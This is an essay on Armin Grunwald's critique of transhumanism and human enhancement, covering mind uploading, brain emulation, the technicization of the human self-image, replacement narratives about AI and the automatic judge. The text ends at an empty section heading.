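# Armin Grunwald's critique of transhumanism and human-enhancement visions

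## Who Armin Grunwald is and which visions he criticises

Armin Grunwald is a German physicist and philosopher who works in technology assessment, which studies the possible consequences of technologies in order to advise policymakers and the public. He heads the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe and the office that advises the German parliament, the Bundestag, on technology. For some twenty years he has examined visions in which technology improves human beings, moves their minds into computers or replaces them. Many of these visions come from transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome basic human limits, including ageing and death. Grunwald has no fundamental ethical objection to consenting adults improving themselves by technical means. He criticises the view of people, and of where history is heading, that often accompanies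 proposals for such improvement.

Grunwald studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Münster and Cologne, according to the profile *Armin Grunwald* by IRMA, an information management association. According to the profile *Armin Grunwald* by the German Ethics Council, a national advisory body, he worked as a software engineering specialist in Cologne and then at the German Aerospace Center. In 1996 he became deputy head of a European academy for technology assessment in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, and in 1998 he qualified as a university lecturer in philosophy at Marburg. He has headed ITAS since 1999 and the parliamentary office since 2002, and has held a chair in the philosophy and ethics of technology in Karlsruhe since 2007. He joined the German Ethics Council in 2021, and his term ended on 13 February 2025 (German Ethics Council, 2025).

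### Technology as a means to human ends

Politicians invented technology assessment. According to Grunwald (2026) in *Science Advice to Parliaments*, members of the US Congress wanted earlier warning of the harmful side effects of new technology. They also wanted expertise of their own, because the president and the departments had far more money and better access to scientific knowledge. In 1972 they created the Office of Technology Assessment. It closed in 1995, after the Republicans had won both houses, but by then several European parliaments had set up similar bodies.

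The German office, known as TAB, dates from 1990. Every five years the Bundestag invites research institutions to bid to run it, and ITAS has done so from the start, often with partners. A parliamentary committee chooses the topics. The contract requires scientific independence and ideological neutrality. The head of the office is responsible for both and takes no instructions from the university in Karlsruhe. Grunwald describes this role with the political scientist Roger Pielke's term "honest broker", meaning an adviser who sets out the possible paths and their consequences and leaves the choice to politicians.

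Near the beginning of *Technikfolgenabschätzung trifft Anthropologie* ("Technology assessment meets anthropology"), Grunwald (2026) lists four questions that such an adviser asks about a technology. Will it do what people want it for? Is the benefit proportionate to the effort? Are there other ways to reach the same end? What unintended effects might it have? With a retinal implant, for example, the adviser would ask whether patients will see with it, whether the gain in sight justifies the surgery and the price, whether a drug or a guide dog would serve as well, and who will end up holding the data that the device collects.

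None of these questions can be answered until somebody has said what the technology is for, which is the main reason technology assessors treat technology as a means. Grunwald writes that humans set the ends, and that every weighing of benefit against risk depends on human criteria. The second reason is that assessors have, he writes, always rejected technological determinism, the doctrine that technology develops by its own laws while people adapt, since it would leave little to shape. The third reason is political. Ideas of a good life or a just society cannot be derived from a scientific model, so Grunwald leaves them to democratic argument and confines the assessor to informing it. He also treated technology as a means when he was a member of the Ethics Council. In a statement that Euro Security reprinted, he summarised the Council's position as being that artificial intelligence (AI)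 "remains a means to ends set by humans".

Grunwald thinks that technical means change their users. New technologies create needs as well as meeting them, and people rearrange their lives around them. But he concedes that his own field, technology assessment, has taken little interest in how this affects human self-understanding. Assessors write about people in social roles, such as decision-makers, experts, consumers and citizens, but they presuppose the human being as such without examining it. Grunwald accepts the description of this as a "blind spot". The omission did little harm when assessors studied things like power stations, but it becomes a difficulty when the object of study is the person. The four questions depend on there being a person whose ends count, and a sufficiently deep intervention might change who that person is and what they want.

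### The 2002 report on converging technologies

The occasion for facing this difficulty was *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a 2002 report that Mihail Roco, an influential science manager, and William Bainbridge published with the US National Science Foundation. It covers the expected merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC). Roco and Bainbridge promised gains in work efficiency and learning, sharper senses and thinking, a revolution in healthcare, direct communication from brain to brain, better interfaces between people and machines, stronger defence capabilities, sustainable development, and relief from the mental decline of old age. Grunwald has quoted this passage at length more than once. Many of these goals are common in research policy, and the passage lists brain-to-brain communication among them in the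 same tone.

According to *La "convergencia de tecnologías" (CT) y la "mejora técnica del ser humano"* (2012), an article in the Spanish philosophy journal *Thémata*, participants in the workshop behind the report recommended a national research priority for converging technologies "focused on enhancing human performance". In *Transhumanism in Emerging Technoscience as a Challenge for the Humanities* (2014), Christopher Coenen, a colleague of Grunwald's at ITAS, describes Bainbridge as a senior transhumanist and reports that participants in the first workshop seriously discussed uploading human minds to computers. Two years after that workshop, Bainbridge wrote that people might come to see their biological lives as an extended childhood before the real life in cyberspace. Established institutions nonetheless backed the initiative, among them the Department of Commerce and the Pentagon's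 research agency DARPA.

Coenen also describes how these visions came to the attention of the German parliament's advisers. In 2001 TAB had begun a study of nanotechnology for the Bundestag. Visions were already a problem for the field because of Eric Drexler, an American engineer whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* had forecast material abundance, indefinite lifespans and self-replicating robots that escape human control. Established nanoscientists were distancing themselves from him. In 2002 the team noticed the NBIC initiative and found it paradoxical that some of the people who condemned Drexler were promoting visions that went just as far. Herbert Paschen, then the head of TAB, decided to discuss these visions in a separate chapter from the state of the science and its applications. In the finished study of 2004, TAB warned readers against dismissing Drexler while overlooking the equally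 sweeping promises of more respectable figures.

For this work the team used vision assessment, an approach that Grunwald in particular had developed shortly before. Technology assessors had usually worried about irrational fears among the public. Now they also examined what scientists and research managers were saying about the future, the ideas behind it and its effects in the present. Grunwald thinks such visions deserve the attention of parliamentary advisers even if they are implausible and nobody ever builds what they describe. Grunwald (2021) points out in *Technische Zukunft des Menschen?* ("A technical future for human beings?") that they have attracted considerable research money and become part of the public debate about technology.

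According to Coenen, the NBIC initiative met a largely critical reception outside the United States and set off a broad academic debate about human enhancement. The idea of convergence still spread. Nanowerk (2008), reporting on a talk by Coenen, noted discussions and research programmes in several European countries, Canada, Africa, Asia and Latin America. The European version tied the converging technologies to a "knowledge society", and the German one tied them to smart microsystems, a much more modest aim than redesigning the human mind. In 2009 Coenen and colleagues completed a study of human enhancement for the European Parliament. By then transhumanism had become a regular subject of technology assessment, a field that began in the US Congress.

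### Four terms and one list

Writers in this debate often blur four terms. Human enhancement is technical intervention meant to raise a healthy person's abilities above their usual level or add new ones. Mind uploading is the proposed transfer or copying of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. The singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and takes over further development. Grunwald usually calls it the "Great Singularity" and connects it with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. These three ideas most often appear together in transhumanism, the movement introduced above. Coenen traces transhumanism's ideas to the period between 1870 and 1930 and calls uploading its core vision, though he notes that not all transhumanists share all of its goals.

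Grunwald (2018) collected examples on two slides headed "Visions and utopias" for a lecture in Mainz, *Technische Zivilisation ohne Menschen?* ("A technical civilisation without people?"). He describes enhancement as new sense organs or limbs that extend what prostheses do, and uploading as the ability to store the contents of consciousness on a hard disk. On transhumanism, he writes that the philosopher Hans Jonas saw the end of humanism as a catastrophe, while the transhumanist sees it as redemption. He describes the singularity as the moment when human-made technology takes control. He put question marks after the last two entries. The slides also mention repair robots in the bloodstream, a lifespan of 250 years within the next few decades, and the fusion of humanity into a single "super-brain".

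The list is a useful survey of the visions that were in circulation, but it is a very mixed target for criticism. It includes performance-enhancing drugs, which are already on sale, and the global super-brain, which may not even be a coherent idea. The items also differ in kind, since enhancement is a class of interventions, transhumanism is a movement and the singularity is an event. Wanting a better memory does not commit someone to wanting the end of the species, and an argument against uploading does not show that stimulants are wrong.

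### Upgrading and replacement

Grunwald divides these visions into two waves. The first, which formed after the 2002 report, concerns the gradual upgrading of people. Its advocates propose adding to the human body and brain piece by piece, until ageing slows or stops and people merge with their machines. The second wave followed the rapid successes of digital technology. Its advocates see algorithms, AI and robots doing more and more things better than people do, and conclude that the future belongs to machines. This second kind of posthuman future does not require anyone to be enhanced. An early form of the distinction appears in a slide from the Mainz lecture, which set the technical upgrading of human beings beside the upgrading of their technical surroundings.

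Grunwald holds that the two visions share a *telos*, the goal towards which a process tends. In both, a technically perfect civilisation replaces the imperfect human one, through a slow transition in the case of enhancement and directly in the case of the singularity. The visions also conflict, because in his view technically improving human beings eventually becomes obsolete if machines are going to carry on civilisation alone. Both reverse the relation between means and end. Technology used to serve purposes that people set, but in these visions it becomes the purpose of history, and human beings are a stage on the way. Grunwald also finds hopes of religious salvation in this reversal.

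Grunwald argues that the first wave joins the second only when its advocates reinterpret individual steps as the start of a passage to a technical civilisation and regard bringing that civilisation about as humanity's task. He does not say that every implant or pill leads to the abolition of humanity. A surgeon who offers a better retinal implant and a patient who wants one do not claim to be building a technical civilisation. How many supporters of enhancement do is an empirical question. Grunwald names Kurzweil, the transhumanist movement and "some" digital visionaries from Silicon Valley, which leaves out many people.

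### The main writings

Two papers from 2007 opened the series. In *Converging Technologies: Visions, Increased Contingencies of the Conditio Humana, and Search for Orientation*, published in the journal *Futures*, Grunwald argued that enhancement could change the human condition. "Contingency" here refers to things that people used to accept as given and may now have to decide. *Nanotechnology – Steps Towards Understanding Human Beings as Technology?*, written with Yannick Julliard, was an early treatment of what he later called technicization, the process by which technical models of people become the dominant view of what people are. In November of that year, he gave a lecture to a general audience in Berlin, *Wir sind die Roboter* ("We are the robots"), in which he asked whether people are already robots or are turning into them (Grunwald 2007). He borrowed the title from the band Kraftwerk.

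*Visions and Ethics in Current Discourse on Human Enhancement*, a 2012 paper Grunwald wrote with Arianna Ferrari and Coenen, is about the enhancement debate itself. According to Coenen, its thesis is that strictly speaking no enhancement technologies exist, because any technology that happens to serve human enhancement counts as one. On this view, the debate is more about a vision of future society than about a set of devices.

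In 2019 Grunwald published a book on the second wave, *Der unterlegene Mensch* ("The inferior human being"), about the spreading feeling that people cannot keep up with algorithms, AI and robots. Three publications followed in 2021. The chapter *Technische Zukunft des Menschen?* sets out the two waves and their convergence, and is the most compact statement of the whole critique. *Wer bist du, Mensch?* ("Human being, who are you?"), a volume Grunwald edited, examines how scientific and technical progress changes the way people understand themselves. *Living Technology*, in English, deals with the border between life and technology and has chapters on gene editing and enhancement.

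In the most recent piece, a July 2026 article on technology assessment and anthropology, Grunwald looks back on two decades of these debates. He proposes that assessors also examine how a technology affects people's understanding of themselves, alongside its ecological, social, political and economic consequences. He admits that the field still has no systematic method for this.

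## What he accepts in human enhancement and why he doubts mind uploading

Grunwald accepts a good deal of human enhancement, under conditions he sets out in *Technische Zukunft des Menschen?*, a chapter in Olivia Mitscherlich-Schönherr's collection *Das Gelingen der künstlichen Natürlichkeit* (2021). The people concerned must be competent and have given informed consent. They must also be able to fit the technology into the way they lead their lives, and it must not determine what they do.

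Grunwald quotes a statement by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank close to transhumanism, which forecasts that we will "redesign ourselves and our children". His conditions exclude redesigning children, because children cannot give informed consent. The conditions presumably also exclude an implant that changes its user's wishes in ways the user cannot revise.

Grunwald's main example is an implant that gives a blind patient some sight. Retinal and cochlear implants replace a lost function, and he regards fitting them as traditional medicine, comparable to supplying a walking aid. But engineers could extend the range of a visual implant's sensor beyond the visible spectrum, so that the user could see in the dark. They could also add a zoom like that of a camera or telescope, which he thinks many people would want for work or leisure. He writes that the step from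 healing to enhancement is technically tiny.

Classifying devices is not a workable way to allow healing and forbid enhancement, because the same implant could serve either purpose. Grunwald does not try to maintain that distinction. For him, what matters is whether the user agreed to the change and can live with it. A patient who agreed to have their sight restored, for example, has not yet agreed to night vision.

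He is more doubtful that life extension is feasible. If ageing is cellular decay, which is medically contested, doctors might slow it by finding and repairing the damage as it occurs. Early enthusiasts for enhancement imagined tiny machines in the blood that would work as a second immune system, heal injuries quickly and stop cancers as they form. Grunwald considers it highly uncertain whether this is possible even in principle. In discussing it, he raises no moral objection to a longer life as such.

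### Risk, access and competition

Even if enhancement is permissible in principle, some ordinary objections remain, including risk and unequal access. In *Visions and Ethics in Current Discourse on Human Enhancement*, Ferrari, Coenen and Grunwald (2012) ask why a society would accept lower safety standards for drugs that healthy people take than for drugs that treat patients. They also complain that discussion of enhancement and social injustice has often stayed general and abstract.

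Competitive pressure is the most troublesome objection for Grunwald because it bears on his own consent condition. Ferrari and colleagues describe a world of rankings and constant evaluation in which more and more people feel compelled to keep improving their performance. Any advantage lasts only until competitors catch up. An employee who takes a stimulant because colleagues take one has consented, but may have had little choice. Ferrari and colleagues therefore warn in the 2012 paper that a radical focus on individual freedom of choice might turn out to be ideology. Grunwald's 2021 condition is about individuals and doesn't specify how much pressure is compatible with free consent. This is a gap in his position, though the problem is not unique to enhancement, since people also take extra degrees and work long hours because their rivals do.

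### Drugs for better thinking

Ferrari and colleagues also object that ethicists' debates mix products already in use, such as cosmetic surgery, with products in development and distant visions. Their test case is drugs that are supposed to improve thinking in healthy people. The term "cognitive enhancement" originally described treatment for the impairments that come with conditions such as dementia and schizophrenia. Ethicists later applied it mainly to healthy users, and several groups of researchers called for new rules. These researchers assumed that such use was already common, especially at universities, and that the drugs worked and would soon work much better.

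The evidence on how many people used drugs to improve their thinking was weak. In an informal poll by the journal *Nature*, 20% of 1,400 respondents from 60 countries reported taking prescription drugs for non-medical reasons to improve their focus, concentration or memory. It was unclear how the respondents were recruited or whether they all read the journal. A German health insurer surveyed 20,000 workers and concluded that 1–2% used "doping" drugs. Some journalists scaled this up to between 800,000 and two million Germans, although the survey did not distinguish between drugs and included antidepressants. A more careful German study of 1,035 school pupils and 512 university students found that 1.55% of the pupils and 0.78% of the students had ever used prescription stimulants to improve their thinking. More had used illegal drugs such as amphetamines, cocaine or ecstasy for the same purpose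 (2.42% of the pupils and 2.93% of the students).

The evidence that the drugs work was no better:

- Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, had moderate positive effects on spatial working memory in some studies of single doses. It improved vigilance but impaired the control of attention.
- Amphetamines helped memory under certain conditions, but they can be addictive and do long-term harm.
- Modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, helped people who had missed sleep. In most studies it did not improve memory, and a dose of 200 or 400 milligrams had effects comparable to 600 milligrams of caffeine. One study found that it led people to overestimate their own performance.

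Ferrari and colleagues found no evidence that any substance gives people extraordinary abilities. They conclude that cognitive enhancement by drugs is a vision rather than an existing technology, and that ethicists should ask why people want it and who is paying for the research.

They show convincingly that the debate had gone beyond the evidence. But they go too far in suggesting that individual consumers have no decision to make until somebody proves a drug safe and effective. Some people were taking these drugs anyway and had to decide with poor information. The studies also date from 2012 or earlier, so they cannot show how common or useful such drugs are now. An effective drug would remove this objection and make the questions about risk and competition more urgent.

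### Futures that sound settled

Grunwald thinks the errors about drugs reflect a habit of language that he calls the "constative future". Writers state that certain developments will become reality at some point, as if reporting a fact, and ignore the alternatives. For example, the think tank's statement about redesigning children includes the unqualified claim that "Healthy lifespans will extend well beyond a century".

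In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) describes how speculative arguments start from a mere possibility and end by demanding action now. His clearest example comes from Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing who sees no difference between saving lives through medicine and saving them by defeating ageing. It is legitimate to ask whether withholding immortality would amount to murder if people could provide it. Without that condition, however, anyone who doubts that the research will succeed is treated as complicit in murder. Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where people first became convinced that the trend was real or at least highly plausible and then discussed what to do.

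Nordmann accepts ethical discussion of enhancements that temporarily affect people but leave their ordinary limits in place, such as glasses or Viagra, because these effects exist. He distinguishes them from the removal of the limits themselves. He thinks attention to ethical problems is scarce, and that philosophers waste it when they debate immortality or the merging of minds with machines. His distinction is hard to apply to Grunwald's implant. A zoom that the user can switch off resembles a pair of glasses, but night vision might be a new sense, and Nordmann counts new senses among the remote prospects.

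Rebecca Roache, a philosopher then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, replied in 2008 with a defence of speculation. Ferrari and colleagues report four reasons she gave. She argued that speculation makes it harder for unethical projects to gain acceptance and that it sometimes motivates important ethical ones. She also thought it an exaggeration to say that preparing for highly speculative scenarios is always inappropriate, and warned that a focus on currently pressing issues may distract people from what is important. She argued that ethics belongs at the start of technical work and gave the example of carbon capture, which she said engineers developed because of ethical concern about global warming. Ferrari and colleagues find her picture too simple because she leaves out history, culture and conflicts of interest and presumes that the right solution is technical.

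One of Nordmann's own examples now supports Roache's position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence rests on a big assumption, and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann called the prospect incredible and treated Bostrom's argument as a trick that shifted the burden of proof. AI has since advanced so far that Bostrom's advice looks much better than Nordmann's dismissal of it. Nordmann's complaint about de Grey still holds, because calling doubters murderers is a bad argument however the research turns out. But ethicists who applied Nordmann's test in 2007 would have ignored a prospect that deserved their attention.

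Grunwald rejects the choice between early and late ethics. He wants the kind of ethical reflection to depend on how much is known. Whether to allow nanoparticles in food is a concrete question for regulators. Nothing in human enhancement needs regulating yet, and early work on it clarifies concepts and alternatives.

He studies even far-fetched visions, partly because they already influence funding, research agendas and sometimes regulation. People base these visions on their present knowledge, values and interests, so an assessor can examine them without predicting the future. He also studies them because of the growth of contingency, which he described in *Futures* in 2007. Once people seriously discuss slowing ageing or extending the senses, leaving both as they are also becomes a choice, which people may have to justify even before the technology exists.

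### The argument against uploading

Grunwald himself argues very little about mind uploading. His 2021 chapter touches on it in a passage about improving the brain. If one models the brain as a machine that stores and processes data, one can imagine backing up its contents, recording everything a person sees in a lifetime with a chip on the optic nerve, or loading books and languages directly into the brain. Grunwald calls such ideas purely speculative and adds that they reveal something about the thinking behind them. This is a judgement about the evidence, and it does not show that uploading is impossible.

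The philosopher Tobias Müller tries to show that in another chapter of Mitscherlich-Schönherr's collection. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Uploading can work only if consciousness is a kind of data structure. It would have to be identical with physical structures in the brain or consist entirely in their causal function.
2. Experience has a felt quality for the one who has it, such as the way red looks. A description of causes and effects does not capture this quality.
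3. A computer transforms strings of symbols according to formal rules. The physics of the machine does not fix the rules, and the rules do not fix what the symbols mean. Programmers and users supply both.
4. Human thinking requires meaning, which depends on experience of the world. It also includes the ability to question any rule that one has been following.
5. A computer that simulated all the physical information about a person's brain would therefore have neither the experience nor the thought of that person.

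Müller also applies the third step to machine learning. A trained system can find patterns that nobody programmed into it, but he holds that it still only matches patterns with patterns. He also does not think medical successes help the case for uploading. Deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes in the brain relieve severe depression or compulsions, shows that physical changes affect the mind, which opponents of uploading also accept. Müller regards mind and body as two aspects of one living organism and does not believe in a separate soul.

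Müller criticises functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Pain, for example, is the state that injury tends to cause and that causes a wish to be rid of it and efforts to protect the body. Müller objects that behaviour is a poor guide to experience. Some surgical patients, paralysed by muscle relaxants, have been awake and in pain without any clear outward sign. This is a good objection to defining pain by behaviour alone. It is weaker against functionalism, because the definition that Müller quotes from the philosopher Ned Block includes relations to other mental states, and the paralysed patient still wants the pain to stop.

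Müller also argues that reductive views rule out reasoning. If each brain event is sufficient to cause the next, thoughts play no causal role, yet scientists must assume that they design experiments for reasons. Those who hold that thoughts are brain events can reply that, if a thought is a brain event, it causes whatever that event causes.

The best-known reply to the second step comes from David Chalmers. Müller cites his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996) for the point that consciousness has no definition in more basic terms. Chalmers agrees that experience is not reducible to causal function, but he thinks that, as a matter of natural law, any system with the right functional organisation has the corresponding experience. He asks readers to imagine that surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour and judgements stay the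 same throughout. If experience faded along the way, the person would at some point insist on seeing bright red while seeing only dull pink, despite thinking clearly. If experience vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that the experience would remain.

If Chalmers is right, Müller's first step fails, because uploading would require only a dependable link between organisation and experience. Chalmers answers the third step by distinguishing a program, which is a set of formal rules, from a running computer, which is a physical system with causes and effects, much as a recipe differs from a cake. This also casts doubt on the fourth step, since a machine that reproduced everything a brain does would also reproduce whatever happens when a person questions a rule.

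Chalmers's thought experiment does not prove his view, because Müller can reply that a chip could copy a neuron's signals and still lack something that living tissue contributes. They disagree about whether the causal organisation of a brain is sufficient for experience. An experiment could not easily settle this, because an accurate copy of a person would say it was conscious whether or not it was. Müller has given reasons to doubt uploading but has not shown that it is impossible. There is also the question of whether the person would survive uploading. A computer could run several copies of the same person, and even if all of them were conscious, it would not follow that the original person had survived as any of them.

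### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation, which matches only a system's outputs, from emulation, which matches them by reproducing the internal causes at a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Chalmers's argument supports only emulation, so a chatbot that sounds like a dead relative is no evidence for uploading.

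Emulating a brain requires a record of its activity, a map of its structure and a working model built from both. Mapping has advanced fastest. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first complete worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Detailed mapping, however, requires a dead brain cut into very thin slices. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no recording method has yet captured every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Some simulations approach the human brain in scale, but they use simplified neurons, and nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

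The largest finished map by number of neurons covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. It contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone*. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons (86 billion), and they write that modelling it "remains out of reach".

Eon Systems has already connected a model of a fly's brain to a virtual body. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model with about 140,000 neurons that steers a simulated fly towards food, makes it stop to clean its antennae and starts it feeding. Much of the movement comes from separate controllers trained to imitate real flies. The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and visual system activity has little influence on the fly's behaviour. The model largely lacks learning, hormones and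 internal states such as hunger. By the definitions above, the virtual fly is partly an attempt at emulation and partly a simulation.

The body may also matter more than a plan to copy only the brain allows for. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, of how a fly's central nervous system interacts with the rest of its body. The map challenges the idea that control of behaviour is centralised. This fits Müller's emphasis on the whole organism, but it does not support his claim that computers cannot have experiences, because engineers could try to model the body too. Uploading a human being can still fairly be called "speculative" in late 2026.

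Müller says most transhumanists expect uploading to become possible, but Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a German philosopher and transhumanist, finds it implausible. Transhumanists like Sorgner can accept Müller's conclusion and still favour longer lives, sharper senses and better memories. Refuting uploading would therefore not refute transhumanism, and Grunwald's consent condition would permit much of the rest of the transhumanist programme.

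## How people come to be described as machines

In his 2007 lecture in Berlin, Grunwald pointed out that hardly anyone would say an artificial hip or a pacemaker turns its wearer into a machine. He is more concerned about a change in how people describe themselves, which he calls technicization (*Technisierung*). This change can also affect people who have no implant.

### From useful model to general image

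Grunwald gave his fullest account of the process in his own chapter of *Technik und Kultur* ("Technology and culture"), a collection that Banse and Grunwald (2010) edited. It has three steps:

1. Doctors or scientists make a technical model of the body for a particular purpose. A surgeon, for example, may treat the heart as a pump in order to repair it. They know what the model leaves out.
2. People take the model out of that setting, forget its limits and present it as a general image of the human (*Menschenbild*), an idea of what human beings are. Such images often carry a judgement of people's worth.
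3. The technical image displaces its rivals, such as the human being as a political animal or as a member of a community whose members talk things over.

If the third step were ever complete, people would regard the technical description of humans as the only permissible one and would no longer acknowledge anything about themselves that it failed to capture.

Grunwald does not object to the first step, and he calls technical models of people indispensable for many scientific purposes. He explains that the second step is tempting because, when doctors use a model to cure patients, it is easy to conclude that the model is the whole truth about the patient.

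People were described as machines long before computers existed. As Grunwald recounts in *Soziale Roboter* ("Social robots", 2022), René Descartes described the human body as a mechanical automaton in 1633, although he held that humans also have a soul. In 1748 the French doctor and philosopher Julien Offray de La Mettrie published *L'Homme-Machine* ("Man a machine"), whose title states its thesis. Clockwork and Newton's mechanics fascinated La Mettrie's contemporaries, and Grunwald thinks that people generally picture themselves in terms of the leading technology of their time. People now describe the brain as a computer, memory as a hard disk, the sense organs as sensors and the nerves as data lines. The historian Yuval Noah Harari goes further and describes humans, like other organisms, as algorithms. Grunwald objects that this leaves out freedom and responsibility, which he considers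 essential to how people describe themselves.

Grunwald distinguishes modeling the brain as a computer from claiming that it is one. In his view, technicization begins when people equate the model with the thing it represents. He is right that a useful model does not prove identity. A safety engineer can put exits in the right places by modeling a crowd as a fluid, even though a crowd is not a fluid. Sometimes, however, the model is literally true, as when surgeons treat the heart as a pump. Claiming that a model is literally true therefore requires evidence, but it is not a mistake in itself. Nor does it lead automatically to the third step. A neuroscientist who believes that the brain is literally a computer can still regard the person who has it as a citizen and a friend. The harm that Grunwald fears comes from treating one description as the only one.

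### Language and implants

In their 2007 paper on nanotechnology, Grunwald and Julliard argued that people will decide whether to understand themselves as technology through how they think and talk about themselves and the consequences they draw, not in operating theatres and laboratories. Grunwald added in 2010 that blaming engineers is one-sided, because unwelcome technicization arises from how a society responds to its devices.

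The theologian and philosopher Anna Puzio pays more attention to the devices. In *Über-Menschen* ("Over-humans"), Puzio (2022) writes that pacemakers, cochlear implants and brain–computer interfaces are already changing how people understand themselves and their bodies. One of her examples is the film hero Iron Man, who refuses to give the US Senate his armoured suit because he and the suit are one.

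Grunwald's writings partly support her. He wrote in 2010 that connecting nerves to electronics encourages people to describe the brain in the language of information technology. In the Berlin lecture, he imagined engineers building an exact copy of the human eye. They would call it version 1.0 and start work on version 2.0, and people might then see normal eyesight as a deficit. So laboratories do influence how people talk. The 2007 thesis is more convincing as a claim about where people still have a choice, since a society can accept the artificial eye without concluding that ordinary eyes are defective.

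How far technicization has gone is uncertain. Grunwald says the technical view of people has reached everyday language, but his evidence is mostly a list of metaphors. People say they need to "let off steam" without believing they are engines. More than 270 years after La Mettrie, people still describe human beings in other ways too. Grunwald leaves open whether the digital image of human beings will prevail or disappear again.

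### Bad people and perfect machines

Grunwald finds the digital image at work in what he calls replacement narratives, stories in which digital technology outdoes human beings and takes their place. He retells four of them in *Technische Zukunft des Menschen?*:

- A digital doctor has all the world's medical knowledge available within seconds, which makes it superior to any human experience.
- A digital teacher talks to thirty pupils at once, says something different to each, never loses patience and marks their work objectively.
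- A digital judge has access to every file in legal history and feels neither sympathy nor antipathy towards the parties.
- A digital politician, authorised by the Bundestag, analyses all of society's data under ethical guidelines that the Bundestag has set. It calculates the best possible solution in a few seconds and turns it into law.

The human counterparts in these stories are moody, selfish, tired or corrupt. Grunwald concedes that teachers, judges and politicians do fail, sometimes catastrophically. But the storytellers generalise from these failures to all people and leave out the many who do their duty without complaint or put the common good before their own advantage.

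The machines, meanwhile, appear only in their ideal form. The researchers Andreas Wendemuth and Susanne Biundo promised in 2012 that technical companions would be "always available, cooperative and trustworthy". Storytellers also claim that algorithms are free of history, unlike human groups with their inherited feuds. Grunwald answers that developers train AI on data from the past, and that this is a central cause of algorithmic discrimination. He is right to object to comparing people at their worst with machines that nobody has built, but this doesn't show that people would win a fair comparison.

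### Who is better, human or algorithm?

A more fundamental objection concerns the comparison itself. The plainest version is in a lecture from July 2019, which Grunwald (2020) published in *Digitale Aufrüstung des Gehirns* ("Digital upgrading of the brain"). Together with his later texts, it yields the following argument:

1. To ask whether a human or an algorithm is better is to compare measurable performances, as a buyer might compare two cars.
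2. The result is a complete verdict on human beings only if a person is the sum of such performances.
3. To regard a person in that way is to regard them as a machine, a "computer on two legs".
4. Anyone who concludes from the comparison that machines are superior to people has therefore assumed the machine image, which is what they needed to prove.

Grunwald concedes that machines may one day do better than humans at everything a technical comparison can cover. He also says that the techno-optimists would be right if human beings were only machines.

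The argument succeeds against the sweeping conclusion that machines are superior to people as such. But Grunwald goes too far when he writes in 2021 that merely asking who is better reduces people to technical systems. A hospital can test radiologists and a program on the same thousand scans to see which finds more tumours, without assuming anything about what else a radiologist is. That result may be all the hospital wants if it is thinking of replacing its radiologists, so Grunwald's argument does little to protect any particular job. It does mean that anyone who argues from better machines to the end of humanity needs further premises.

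### Machines that "think" and "decide"

Grunwald also blames the words used to describe machines. Journalists like to ask whether the computer in a self-driving car should be allowed to decide over life and death, taking for granted that a computer can decide. In his view, algorithms and robots calculate and evaluate data, but they do not think, act, judge or decide. Describing them in human terms gives them a dignity they do not have and makes their supposed superiority more impressive.

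Grunwald illustrates where such feelings can lead with the example of Boomer, a bomb-disposal robot destroyed in Iraq. The American soldiers who had worked with it held an improvised military funeral and gave it two medals. He thinks that human-sounding descriptions can be self-fulfilling. If everyone believed that robots deserved rights because they resemble people, robots could get them even if the resemblance was only a simulation.

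These words are hard to avoid, even for Grunwald. In the 2021 chapter he writes that AI has made digital technology capable of learning, if only in a rudimentary form, and in the 2026 article he mentions "digitally made decisions" that affect the passengers of self-driving cars. He could call this harmless shorthand, but the journalists could say the same of their own wording. Saying that machines only calculate also won't persuade someone who thinks that deciding is a kind of calculating. Here Grunwald assumes that what machines do is different in kind from what people do, even though he accuses the digital visionaries of assuming that people are machines.

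### The automatic judge

Grunwald's best example of what a machine would miss is the work of a judge. He says that an automatic judge would fail to grasp the nature of law, which does not consist in executing rules. He uses Immanuel Kant's distinction between determining judgement, which places a case under a given rule, and reflecting judgement, which starts from the particular case and looks for the principle that fits it. A judge needs both to do justice to the individual case.

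Suppose a law lets landlords end a lease when the rent is a month late, and a tenant paid late because she was unconscious in hospital. Under the rule as written, she loses her home. A good judge would ask whether the rule was meant for someone like her.

A defender of the automatic judge could answer that Grunwald has an old kind of program in mind. A system trained on thousands of past judgments might learn that courts make allowances for tenants in hospital, even if nobody had written the exception down. The defender could also propose having experienced lawyers read rulings without knowing whether a judge or a machine wrote them. If the lawyers preferred the machine's rulings, Grunwald would have to say what they lacked. He could reply that training on old judgments ties the machine to the past, including past prejudices, but human judges also follow precedent and have prejudices.

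A better reason to keep human judges is that someone who loses their home or freedom can reasonably demand a decision from a person who has to answer for it. A brilliant law student may write better rulings than the local judge but still has no authority to send anyone to prison. This argument fits Grunwald's view that humans set the ends and bear the responsibility, but it concerns who is entitled to judge and does not show that a machine would judge badly.

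### Is there a difference in kind?

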